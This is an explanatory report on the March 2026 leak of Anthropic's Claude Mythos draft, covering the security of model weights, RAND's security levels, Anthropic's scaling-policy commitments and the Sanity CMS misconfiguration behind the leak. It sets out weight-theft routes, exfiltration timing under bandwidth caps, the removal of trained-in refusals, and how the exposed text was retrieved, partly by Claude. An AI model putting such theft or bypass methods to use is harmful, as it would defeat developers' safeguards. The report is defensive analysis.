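# The Claude Mythos leak and the security of unreleased AI models

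## What a frontier AI developer has to protect

Nolan's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (2026), published in Fortune magazine on 26 March 2026, revealed that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had left close to 3,000 unpublished website files open to the public. They included a draft blog post that announced a new model, Claude Mythos, and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Commentators soon asked whether Anthropic could protect the model itself if it could not protect a blog draft.

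That question combines things that a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) stores in quite different places. These are launch announcements, the source code of its products, access to a model while it runs, and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Knowing where each is kept and who handles it helps in judging what a leak of one implies about the safety of another.

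### Four kinds of asset

Information about unreleased models includes their names, capabilities and launch plans. It is kept in ordinary office software, including slides, email, draft posts and the content management system (CMS), which stores a website's text and files and supplies them to its pages. Many people need it, including marketing staff, outside software suppliers and the early customers who try the model before launch. The harm from a leak is mostly commercial and short-lived, because the company plans to publish much of this material anyway. Nolan recalls that Apple revealed the names of new iPhones in 2018 through a publicly readable file on its website, a few hours before the launch. A leaked description of an unreleased model might do somewhat more harm than a phone's name, since a thief could use it to decide which model is worth stealing.

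Product source code is the human-written software around the model, including the apps, the servers and the tools the model uses to edit files or run commands. It is stored in shared repositories, on engineers' laptops and in automated build systems, and some of it ships to customers in the product. Rivals can copy the design from leaked code, and attackers can search it for flaws. The developer can fix the flaws and keep rewriting the code, so a leaked copy becomes outdated.

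Some code is worth much more than that because it contains algorithmic insights, the term *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include training methods and "scaffolding", which steers a finished model through a long task and is often product code. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a thief could skip years of work. Insights are hard to protect because the same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the heads of the people who wrote it.

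Someone with access to a running model can send it requests and read its answers, but the weights stay on the developer's machines. The public has this access to released models through apps and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Only employees, contractors and selected partners have access to unreleased models. An outsider who gets in can use the model only while the access lasts. The developer can log the requests, refuse them and close the account.

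However, a developer cannot take back what an outsider has already extracted. In distillation, someone collects a model's outputs in bulk and trains a different model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes this as an attack on the original model. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces an imitation of the original model, and the imitator still has to pay to train it.

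Model weights are stored as very large files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, put frontier models at terabytes each. The files sit in data centres, on the machines that train the model and those that answer users' requests. Many systems handle them, and RAND distinguished those for training, research, internal use, public API service and installations at other organisations' sites. Most work with a model only requires running it, so few people need to read the whole file. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should have authorised access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable.

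### Why stolen weights are the gravest loss

A developer cannot revoke leaked model weights the way it can change a leaked password. Anyone who has the file can make more copies, and deleting the original does not affect them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the same loss of control when developers publish their weights on purpose, though those developers have at least had the chance to decide whether the model is safe to release.

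RAND cited two earlier leaks, of a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, but treated only one as a clear example of a leading model getting out permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still recorded no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, possibly because a leak is not necessarily a theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is mildly reassuring at best, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

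The second reason is that a thief can escape the developer's safeguards. Some of these sit outside the model, such as request filters, monitoring for misuse and the power to ban an account, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Others are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse help with a cyberattack, but the thief can train them away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. The danger of a theft therefore grows with the model's capabilities, and it is high for a model with exceptional hacking skills.

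Weights are also expensive to produce. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, and those figures exclude the earlier research. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief would need suitable computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

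In later work for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly dispute this ranking. They point out that stolen weights give a thief one model, whereas a stolen training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. They think the method is in some respects the greater strategic prize. That seems right for a state or a large company with its own data centres and researchers. It is much less true of a criminal group, which could only sell a training method. Stolen weights still pose the greatest risk of sudden and irreversible harm, because anyone with the machines to run them can use them at once. They also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

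### Misconfigurations, intrusions and insiders

RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights. This report groups them into three routes, which also lead to the developer's other assets.

A misconfiguration is a wrong or forgotten setting that exposes a system without anyone breaking in. It allows unauthenticated access, which means visitors can get data without a login or key. Anthropic's CMS leak happened this way because the system made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private. RAND lists incorrect configuration among the ways to bypass the main security system entirely, along with extra copies left in less protected places. For model weights, extra copies are more worrying, because a thief needs only one duplicate that a researcher forgot, however well the original is protected.

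In an intrusion, an outsider gets past the protections, typically by exploiting a software flaw, tricking an employee out of a password or going through a supplier. The unauthorised copying of data that follows is called exfiltration. Intrusions often start outside the target's own systems. The breach of LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, are among the more expensive means of intrusion. Capable states collect them in advance and use them against many targets. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies have all suffered severe breaches, so heavy spending on security does not guarantee protection.

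An insider already has legitimate access. Insiders may act from a grievance or for money, or under blackmail, and a foreign service may have placed them in the company to begin with. The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about a great deal but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Frontier developers appear to take the point: Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Malice is not even necessary. For know-how, as opposed to weights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks. (Nobody recites a terabyte of numbers at a party.)

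In practice the routes overlap, because an intruder with an employee's password looks the same to the computers as the employee. Measures against insiders therefore also work against many outsiders, but the reverse is not generally true. RAND stresses that spending more on defenses against software attacks does nothing to make up for a gap in physical security or staff vetting.

### RAND's five security levels

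Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND's report defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest kind of operation that a system at that level could probably defeat. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who estimated how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for five classes of attacker. The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the matching attack became realistic. Each level also includes the defences of the levels below it.

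| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access control, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying; two independent layers of security |
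| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

Up to SL3, a company mostly does ordinary security unusually well, but from SL4 on, it has to assume that the attacker can defeat any given piece of software, so it must build the critical protections into hardware. One such protection is a physical limit on outgoing data. Copying out a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but about three months over a connection physically capped at one megabit per second, which gives the defenders a fair chance to notice. RAND's experts debated heatedly whether a developer can impose such a cap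 on a system that serves customers all day. Some called it incredibly useful and cheap, others ineffective and crippling.

They also disagreed more broadly about the top of the scale. A few thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's wording reflects this disagreement. It wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to. In 2024, RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and RAND expected that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

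Neither the scale nor that judgement has changed much since. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale in 2026 without changing its definitions. They relabelled the original steps as weight security levels and added five parallel levels for algorithmic insights, so that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of getting developers to adopt stronger security. They concluded that legally binding standards offered the best prospect of protection against states, at the highest cost to industry.

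The most concrete attempt at the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from the frontier developers. Its preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), aims to make SL5 available to developers by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It would confine each set of weights to a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Any transfer too large for the capped link would require encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might rule out training one model across several distant sites, as developers now do. They also found current AI chips inadequate. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for instance,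 memory protection depends on the host computer's processor, which an attacker may already control.

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). By RAND's definitions, that means reasonable protection against criminals, perhaps with gaps, and no dependable protection against a capable state. Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to any favourable assessment made without such access.

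## How Anthropic said it protected model weights before the leak

By the time of the leak, Anthropic had applied a higher security standard to its strongest models for ten months. The standard was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. The RSP required stronger protections for more capable models. The baseline was AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Anthropic had to move up to ASL-3 for a model that passed a threshold of dangerous capability, or if it could not rule out that the model had passed one.

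Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These protections are meant for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the move as a precaution, since the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. To limit misuse by customers, ASL-3 relies mainly on filters that block answers about such weapons. It also includes the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the filters.

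### Which attackers the standard covered

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in effect from 14 May 2025, committed the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The policy lists which attackers this covers, with important exceptions.

| | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Groups without state backing | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws |
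| States | Broad campaigns that use known techniques | Operations aimed at Anthropic in particular, through new attack methods or a compromised insider |
| Insiders | People with no access to the systems that process weights | People who have such access or can request it |

On RAND's scale, the closest match is SL3. The main difference concerns employees, whom RAND includes at SL3 and Anthropic covers only in part.

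To meet the standard, Anthropic had to map the likely attacks, follow recognised security practice, plan audits, and document how its models would stay protected on other companies' machines. It also expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security. In May 2025, 5.2 percent were, which Anthropic counted as meeting the commitment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether these measures were good enough and then informed the board. If the company could not reach the standard, even with temporary substitute measures, it was supposed to delete the weights.

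Anthropic judged its own compliance, though outside experts were involved. It reported that third-party auditors had suggested important improvements to its first design, and that outside testers simulate attacks on its systems. It gave no results from those simulations, so readers learn which defences exist but very little about how well they work.

### The insiders excluded in May 2025

The last row of the table was new. Until version 2.2, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated insider", whether or not a state was involved.

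The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone, even a junior engineer, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The definition excludes employees who have neither, however skilled they are at hacking.

In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) called this a minor revision to a footnote. In the changelog of version 2.2, it explained that the weapons threat that triggered ASL-3 involves large numbers of people obtaining an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the filters) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly changed the overall risk.

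The first reason is weaker than it looks because a stolen file can spread from one person to many, just as a jailbreak can. A single thief who posts the weights online permanently gives everyone an unguarded copy. The argument does work for a thief who steals for profit or for a government, who has good reason to keep the file private. The second reason is about how many people could do it, but the number of possible thieves is a poor guide to the damage because one thief can release the weights to everyone.

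A security commitment that covers criminals but excludes insiders is also hard to apply, because a gang using an engineer's password looks just like the engineer. Anthropic therefore needed controls that would stop someone who had hijacked an account, even though it did not promise to stop the account's owner.

Critics were suspicious because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it declared the standard met. A later account from inside the company partly supports them. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the next rewrite of the policy, recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that there was confusion about the company's goal. Some people believed that even technical employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others understood the goal to be lower,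 and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower goal.

### What a thief would have to get past

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it announced more than 100 security controls, most of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. Nine months later, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed the ten most notable.

A criminal group seeking the weights might start by sending an engineer to a fake login page. The page would collect nothing the group could use, because employees log in with a physical security key that works only with the genuine site. The group might then try to steal a login token, the small piece of data that keeps a user signed in. A stolen token would be of little use on the group's own computers, because Anthropic's systems accept only devices the company manages and reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. Privileged logins also expire every hour.

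The attackers' remaining option is the engineer's own laptop, which is on the right network and already trusted. Allowlisting restricts the laptop to programs that Anthropic has approved in advance. Anthropic claimed only that this, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A flaw in an approved program could still let the attackers in.

Full control of the laptop would still not give the group the weights. Under two-party control, an employee who needs them must confirm the request with the physical key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at that moment. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker with one hijacked account therefore has to hijack a second one or fool a colleague.

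The easier way to get the weights may be to fool a colleague into approving the request. The *Risk Report* describes a different kind of approval, in which employees check commands before Claude runs them on their computers. Anthropic found these checks weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop being careful. Requests for model weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but requiring a second person's approval protects the weights only if that person is prepared to refuse.

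Even if the colleague approves, the group must still move the file somewhere useful. Anthropic separates its more sensitive systems from the others, so access to one does not automatically give access to the next. Technical rules also prevent anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the protected area, which should stop careless researchers as well as thieves.

Monitoring runs alongside all of these steps. Anthropic collects security logs in one place, where software scans for unusual activity and raises alerts. It also sets out honeypots, which are decoys that employees have no legitimate reason to touch. Its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included fake model weights that would reveal a theft if the thief opened them.

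Anthropic knew that wrong settings could undo much of this. It listed misconfigured cloud resources among an attacker's possible routes, and its 2024 plans included regular audits to find them. In May 2025 it still had work to do on "exceptions and bypasses", cases in which a control did not apply, and it did not publish how many there were.

### The limit on outbound data

Anthropic presented its egress bandwidth control, which limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, as the control most specific to AI. It works on the same principle as the physical cap that RAND places at SL4, and it can give defenders more time even against attackers who have got past the other defences.

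The time needed to transfer a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Anthropic has not published its bandwidth limit, so the numbers below are illustrative and assume a cap of 1 megabyte a second.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| A large model's weights | 3 terabytes | about 35 days |
| A smaller model's weights | 1 terabyte | about 11.6 days |
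| 3,000 website files of 1 megabyte each | 3 gigabytes | 50 minutes |
| One draft blog post | 10 kilobytes | a hundredth of a second |

At one megabyte a second, transferring the 1-terabyte file would take a million seconds. The draft is a hundred million times smaller, so its transfer would finish before any alarm could go off.

A thief could cut the 11.6 days to about three by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality. Sending the uncompressed weights at a tenth of the permitted speed would make the traffic less conspicuous, but the theft would take almost four months. The cap also has to cover every outbound connection, since a thief could use any connection without a limit instead. This may be why Anthropic found that the work also helped by forcing the company to find out where its data was going. In May 2025 Anthropic still called the limits "preliminary"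 and expected to lower them over time.

A cap like this does not protect documents, and lowering it would not help, because a model's answers are also text. A thousand words take up about 6 kilobytes, so the imagined connection could carry some 160 answers of that length every second, which is why a company can slow the connection so drastically and still do business. Any cap that lets the answers out will also let out a blog draft or a written training method.

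The cap on outbound data applies to the computers that hold the weights. A draft in a website's content management system is stored elsewhere, so the cap doesn't cover it. Anthropic's activation report described weight protection as one part of a security programme that also covered customer data and other intellectual property, but the company's detailed public promises were about the weights.

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

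Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres then hold copies of the weights. In November 2025 this led to the most detailed public challenge to Anthropic's claim that it met its own standard. Habryka made it in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), posted on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety.

Oliver Habryka's argument starts from the policy's list of attackers, which includes corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations that compete with Anthropic. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the thieves would have almost unlimited physical access to machines with Claude's weights on them. They could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine they chose. A competent team could then read the weights out of memory. Habryka pointed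 out that Anthropic itself had published a paper on the measures needed to prevent this, most of which were not yet standard in data centres.

He thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had made a specific promise and was probably not keeping it, but he did not call the company reckless.

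Two people from Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for any of the companies named, though he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. This makes his first reply less reassuring than it sounds, because if a cloud provider's executives count as excluded insiders, Anthropic can apply the standard everywhere without promising protection against them.

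Karnofsky, the second to reply, also considered the scenario out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve of it. At this level of capability, he was worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and security that kept out most opportunistic thieves seemed sufficient to him. Habryka objected that if "insider" included everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines, the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100.

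Karnofsky then narrowed his position, explaining that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not know why the policy referred to systems that process the weights. On this reading, Anthropic did promise to stop attacks by a data-centre worker who can touch the machine but has no permission to read the weights. His impression was that the company was highly protected against such people, though he stressed that the judgement was not his to make.

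The policy's wording supports Habryka, because the footnote defining insiders is attached to the words "internal employees" and a separate requirement covers partners' data centres. But by the end of the exchange, the wording mattered less than whether someone at a cloud provider could actually extract the weights. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which give Amazon employees no means of reading customers' data and which the security firm NCC Group had reviewed without finding gaps. This is good evidence that a rogue administrator could not extract the weights, but weaker evidence that a team with physical access to the machine and its employer's approval could not.

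Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the contracts and technical details are secret. Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. Karnofsky had promised to press for clearer language in the next version of the policy. But when Anthropic restated the standard in February 2026, it again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights and did not specify whether these included a cloud provider's staff.

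### What the February 2026 policy changed

On 24 February 2026, a month before the leak, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The main security change concerned models more dangerous than those it had at the time. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic expected to require the same for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. If it could not provide the required protections, it was to stop training and releasing such models.

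Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. It moved security at roughly RAND's SL4, the first level aimed at state hackers, into its recommendations for the industry. Instead of a fixed requirement, Anthropic promised ambitious security research and closer monitoring of its own AI development, with dated but non-binding goals in a new Frontier Safety Roadmap. It also dropped detailed lists of required controls for future models because it considered them too rigid.

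Anthropic's official reason was that developers faced a collective action problem. It argued that if careful developers stopped to build better defences while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It promised to delay its own work if it had a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures that it had yet to match.

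According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline came late. He also thought the old rules distorted the company's risk assessments, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have had such serious consequences.

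One objection to this reasoning is that a company can describe any safety promise it finds too burdensome as a design flaw. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, took this objection seriously in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They judged that Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the commitment to pause, and feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also noted that Anthropic would largely set its own goals and grade its own progress. They suggested commitments that Anthropic could have made alone with little sacrifice, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

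Even so, they came to a mildly favourable view. Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they pointed out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed it to lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. They also stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. This last point matters most for the weights Anthropic held in March 2026, because the new policy made them no easier to steal than they had been in January. But the policy did remove the obligation to strengthen protections before building something more dangerous.

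Version 2.2 of the policy listed cyber operations, including the discovery of new chains of software flaws, as a capability that might call for stronger safeguards, but set no threshold. Williams and Freund observed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations, and guessed that Anthropic had come to think they were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. A month later, the leaked draft warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks from Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had already built. Neither version of the policy required stronger protection of the weights based on a model's hacking ability.

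Karnofsky also had doubts about the emphasis on weights. The old policy had made Anthropic concentrate on a handful of measures, especially limits on outbound data. He still considered those limits a reasonable bet, but he suspected that the company would have met the lower reading of ASL-3 without them. He worried that it might have underinvested in what he called the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect everything a company has. He was giving his personal opinion and, as far as his account shows, was not on the security team. He published it on 24 February, before anyone outside Anthropic had reported that its unpublished website files were open to the public.

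## 26 March 2026: how the Mythos draft became public

Anthropic kept its draft announcement of Claude Mythos with the other text for its website, in an outside supplier's CMS. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, an investigation published on the personal website iter.ca, reports that the draft was created and last edited on 13 March 2026. On Thursday 26 March, Fortune told Anthropic that the public could read its unpublished files. *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the draft was available until that evening. Fortune published its first article at 10:25 pm Eastern time and a second, about the model, two minutes later.

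These dates do not show how long the draft was exposed. If it became readable on the day of its last edit, anyone could have read it for 13 days before the news came out. The iter.ca investigation suggests that whoever found it may have been watching a live feed of changes to the CMS. Such a person would have seen the draft as soon as it became readable, so the delay is a little odd. Perhaps the finder kept quiet for a while, or the draft became readable some time after its last edit.

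### Who found the files

Nolan's two articles of that night describe the researchers differently. The first names only Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, whom Fortune had asked to assess the material. The second, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), adds Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX. Nolan writes there that Paz and Pauwels "separately located and reviewed" the documents, but still describes Pauwels as someone Fortune asked to review them. Pauwels therefore appears both as someone who found the documents and as the outside expert who checked them. "Separately" might mean that the two researchers worked independently of each other or of Fortune.

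Other outlets don't settle the matter. Quartz credited Nolan with identifying the data and wrote that both researchers assessed it at Fortune's request. OODA Loop's *Leak reveals Anthropic’s ‘Mythos,’ a powerful AI model* credited independent security researchers. On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding tool Claude Code. Nolan's (2026) report that day, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, described the Mythos draft as "obtained by Fortune". That could mean somebody gave Fortune the draft, but journalists also use "obtained" for material they downloaded themselves.

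Paz may have found the files and alerted Fortune, which asked Pauwels to check, and Pauwels may then have located them independently. This is a guess, and it contradicts Quartz's account.

How many people could have found the files matters more for judging Anthropic's security than who found them first. The iter.ca investigation started from a copy of the draft that a user called M1Astra had archived. That copy still contained the request someone had sent to the CMS, so at least one reader had taken the text directly from the CMS.

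### How a text can be public without a web page

Anthropic's CMS, made by a company called Sanity, is "headless", meaning that it stores text and files but does not build web pages. When someone visits Anthropic's website, Anthropic's own server fetches the text from Sanity, puts it into a page template and sends the finished page to the visitor's browser, which never fetches the text from Sanity itself.

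However, Sanity also answers requests from elsewhere through its API. Sanity's *Keeping your data safe* explains that a customer can make a dataset, the collection that holds a site's content, public or private. Anyone can search a public dataset without logging in, which suits websites where the visitor's browser fetches the text directly. Anthropic's website did not work that way, so the company had no apparent use for anonymous access. According to iter.ca, anonymous access was Sanity's default, and Anthropic had not turned it off.

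This meant a text could be public without appearing on any page. Presumably nobody had yet set Anthropic's server to build a page for the Mythos draft. An employee checking the website would have seen nothing wrong, and a reader following links would not have found the draft, but someone who sent the right request directly to the CMS would have received the whole text.

The CMS was not hard to find, because image addresses on Anthropic's website revealed which supplier the company used and which project belonged to it. The iter.ca investigator then asked Claude to try some requests, and Claude retrieved the text behind Anthropic's web pages. Nolan had pointed out that AI coding tools make such discoveries easier because they can scan collections of files and recognise patterns in the names. Claude's success supports this to a degree, although the investigator already suspected where the problem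 was.

### Two explanations of the error

The cybersecurity professionals who spoke to Fortune blamed the CMS's default setting, which made uploaded files public. Anthropic appeared to have forgotten to change it for some files.

This explanation doesn't fit the draft very well. Nolan described the draft as structured data for a web page, with headings and a publication date. That sounds like text written in the CMS, and Sanity handles such text differently from uploaded files.

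The iter.ca investigation suggests that Anthropic had published the draft inside the CMS but had not yet set up a web page to display it. Publishing in this sense only marks a text as ready for the website to fetch, but because anonymous access was still on, anyone could fetch it.

The author saw directly that anonymous access was on, but inferred that someone had published the draft. According to Sanity's documentation, a request without a login can never read a draft, even in a public dataset. This strongly supports the inference. If strangers read the Mythos announcement without logging in, the CMS must have stored it as a published document, even if Anthropic called it a draft.

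Why it was stored that way is still unknown. An employee may have published it too early, perhaps to prepare the page. Alternatively, code may have created it directly in published form, without anyone pressing a publish button. Sanity explains that its editing program gives new documents random identifiers, while a developer's code can choose a name, and the Mythos document had a readable name. That is thin evidence, so this second explanation is speculation.

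Sanity's documentation also casts doubt on what Fortune's experts said about uploaded files. The table shows what the documentation says about an ordinary dataset.

| Content | In a public dataset | In a private dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Anyone can search for it and read it | Only people or programs with a login or key can read it |
| Draft text | Only people or programs with a login or key can read it | Only people or programs with a login or key can read it |
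| Uploaded files | Anyone can look up a file's address and open it | Anyone who already has the address can open the file |

According to Sanity's *Asset visibility*, individual files can be made private only in the Media Library, a separate product, and not in an ordinary dataset. Unless Anthropic used the Media Library, its employees could not have forgotten to mark a file private.

Making the dataset private, which takes one setting, would still have hidden the draft and made the other files very hard to find. Strangers could no longer have looked up those files' addresses, and guessing an address is impractical because each contains a long code calculated from the file's contents.

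Fortune's explanation implies that Anthropic employees repeatedly overlooked a privacy setting, perhaps over years. If the dataset setting was at fault instead, a single wrong choice when someone set up the website could have exposed everything, and later employees may never have known. The second explanation seems more likely, and it fits Anthropic's own phrase, "human error in the CMS configuration". It does not reflect much better on the company, since a routine check of who could read the dataset would have found the problem.

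### The deleted draft that strangers could still read

Anthropic's first fix was incomplete. Nolan reported that after Fortune's warning, the company stopped the public from searching the data store and retrieving documents from it. The iter.ca investigation, however, found that anonymous access was still on. A request for the draft returned only a message that the document did not exist, presumably because Anthropic had deleted it, but a request for the document as it had stood at an earlier time returned the full text.

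Sanity keeps old versions of documents for 3 days on free accounts, 90 days on the middle plan and 365 days for large companies, according to its *History experience*. According to the January 2026 version of Sanity's *History*, anyone who can read a document can also read all its earlier versions. Only private datasets required a login. Anthropic's dataset was public, so its history was public as well.

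The hole affected much more than the Mythos draft. According to iter.ca, anyone could read every stored version of every post in Anthropic's CMS. That could include sentences that editors had removed before publication, or an early version of an announcement that the company later toned down. Fortune's figure of nearly 3,000 files probably excludes these earlier versions, and nobody appears to have published a count of them.

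The author thought that Sanity's customers could not switch this behaviour off, but Sanity's *Data retention policy* describes a purge command they can use to permanently delete a document and its history. Anthropic could have purged the draft, but it would also have had to purge every other document that contained confidential text. Turning off anonymous access was simpler and protected all the text at once. Neither measure immediately removes every copy of a file, because copies of deleted files can stay on public delivery servers until they expire.

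The author emailed Anthropic about the old versions at 10 pm on 26 March. Anthropic replied in nine minutes and had turned off all anonymous access by the time the author woke the next morning. The account does not give a time zone. If the time was Eastern, the email went out 25 minutes before Fortune's first article. A time zone further west seems more likely because the author started investigating only after seeing the leak, although copies of the draft may have circulated before Fortune published.

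Anthropic replied within nine minutes, late on a Thursday evening, which suggests that someone there was watching for reports and had the authority to act on them. But in both cases Anthropic seems to have learned of the problem from an outsider. The first repair also dealt with the document that Fortune had pointed out but left open the setting that had exposed it, a common mistake in hurried repairs.

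Sanity seems to have tightened its rules later. Its *History API reference*, a newer version of the documentation, requires a login for every request for old versions. The reference does not explain the change or mention Anthropic.

By then, the repair could not make the draft private again. On 27 March, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that what appeared to be the leaked posts had surfaced online and matched Fortune's description.

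### What the files contained

The nearly 3,000 files that Pauwels counted for Fortune included images, PDFs and audio. The number makes the leak sound worse than it was, because many of the files were leftovers from earlier posts, such as unused banners and logos. A handful of the documents were sensitive.

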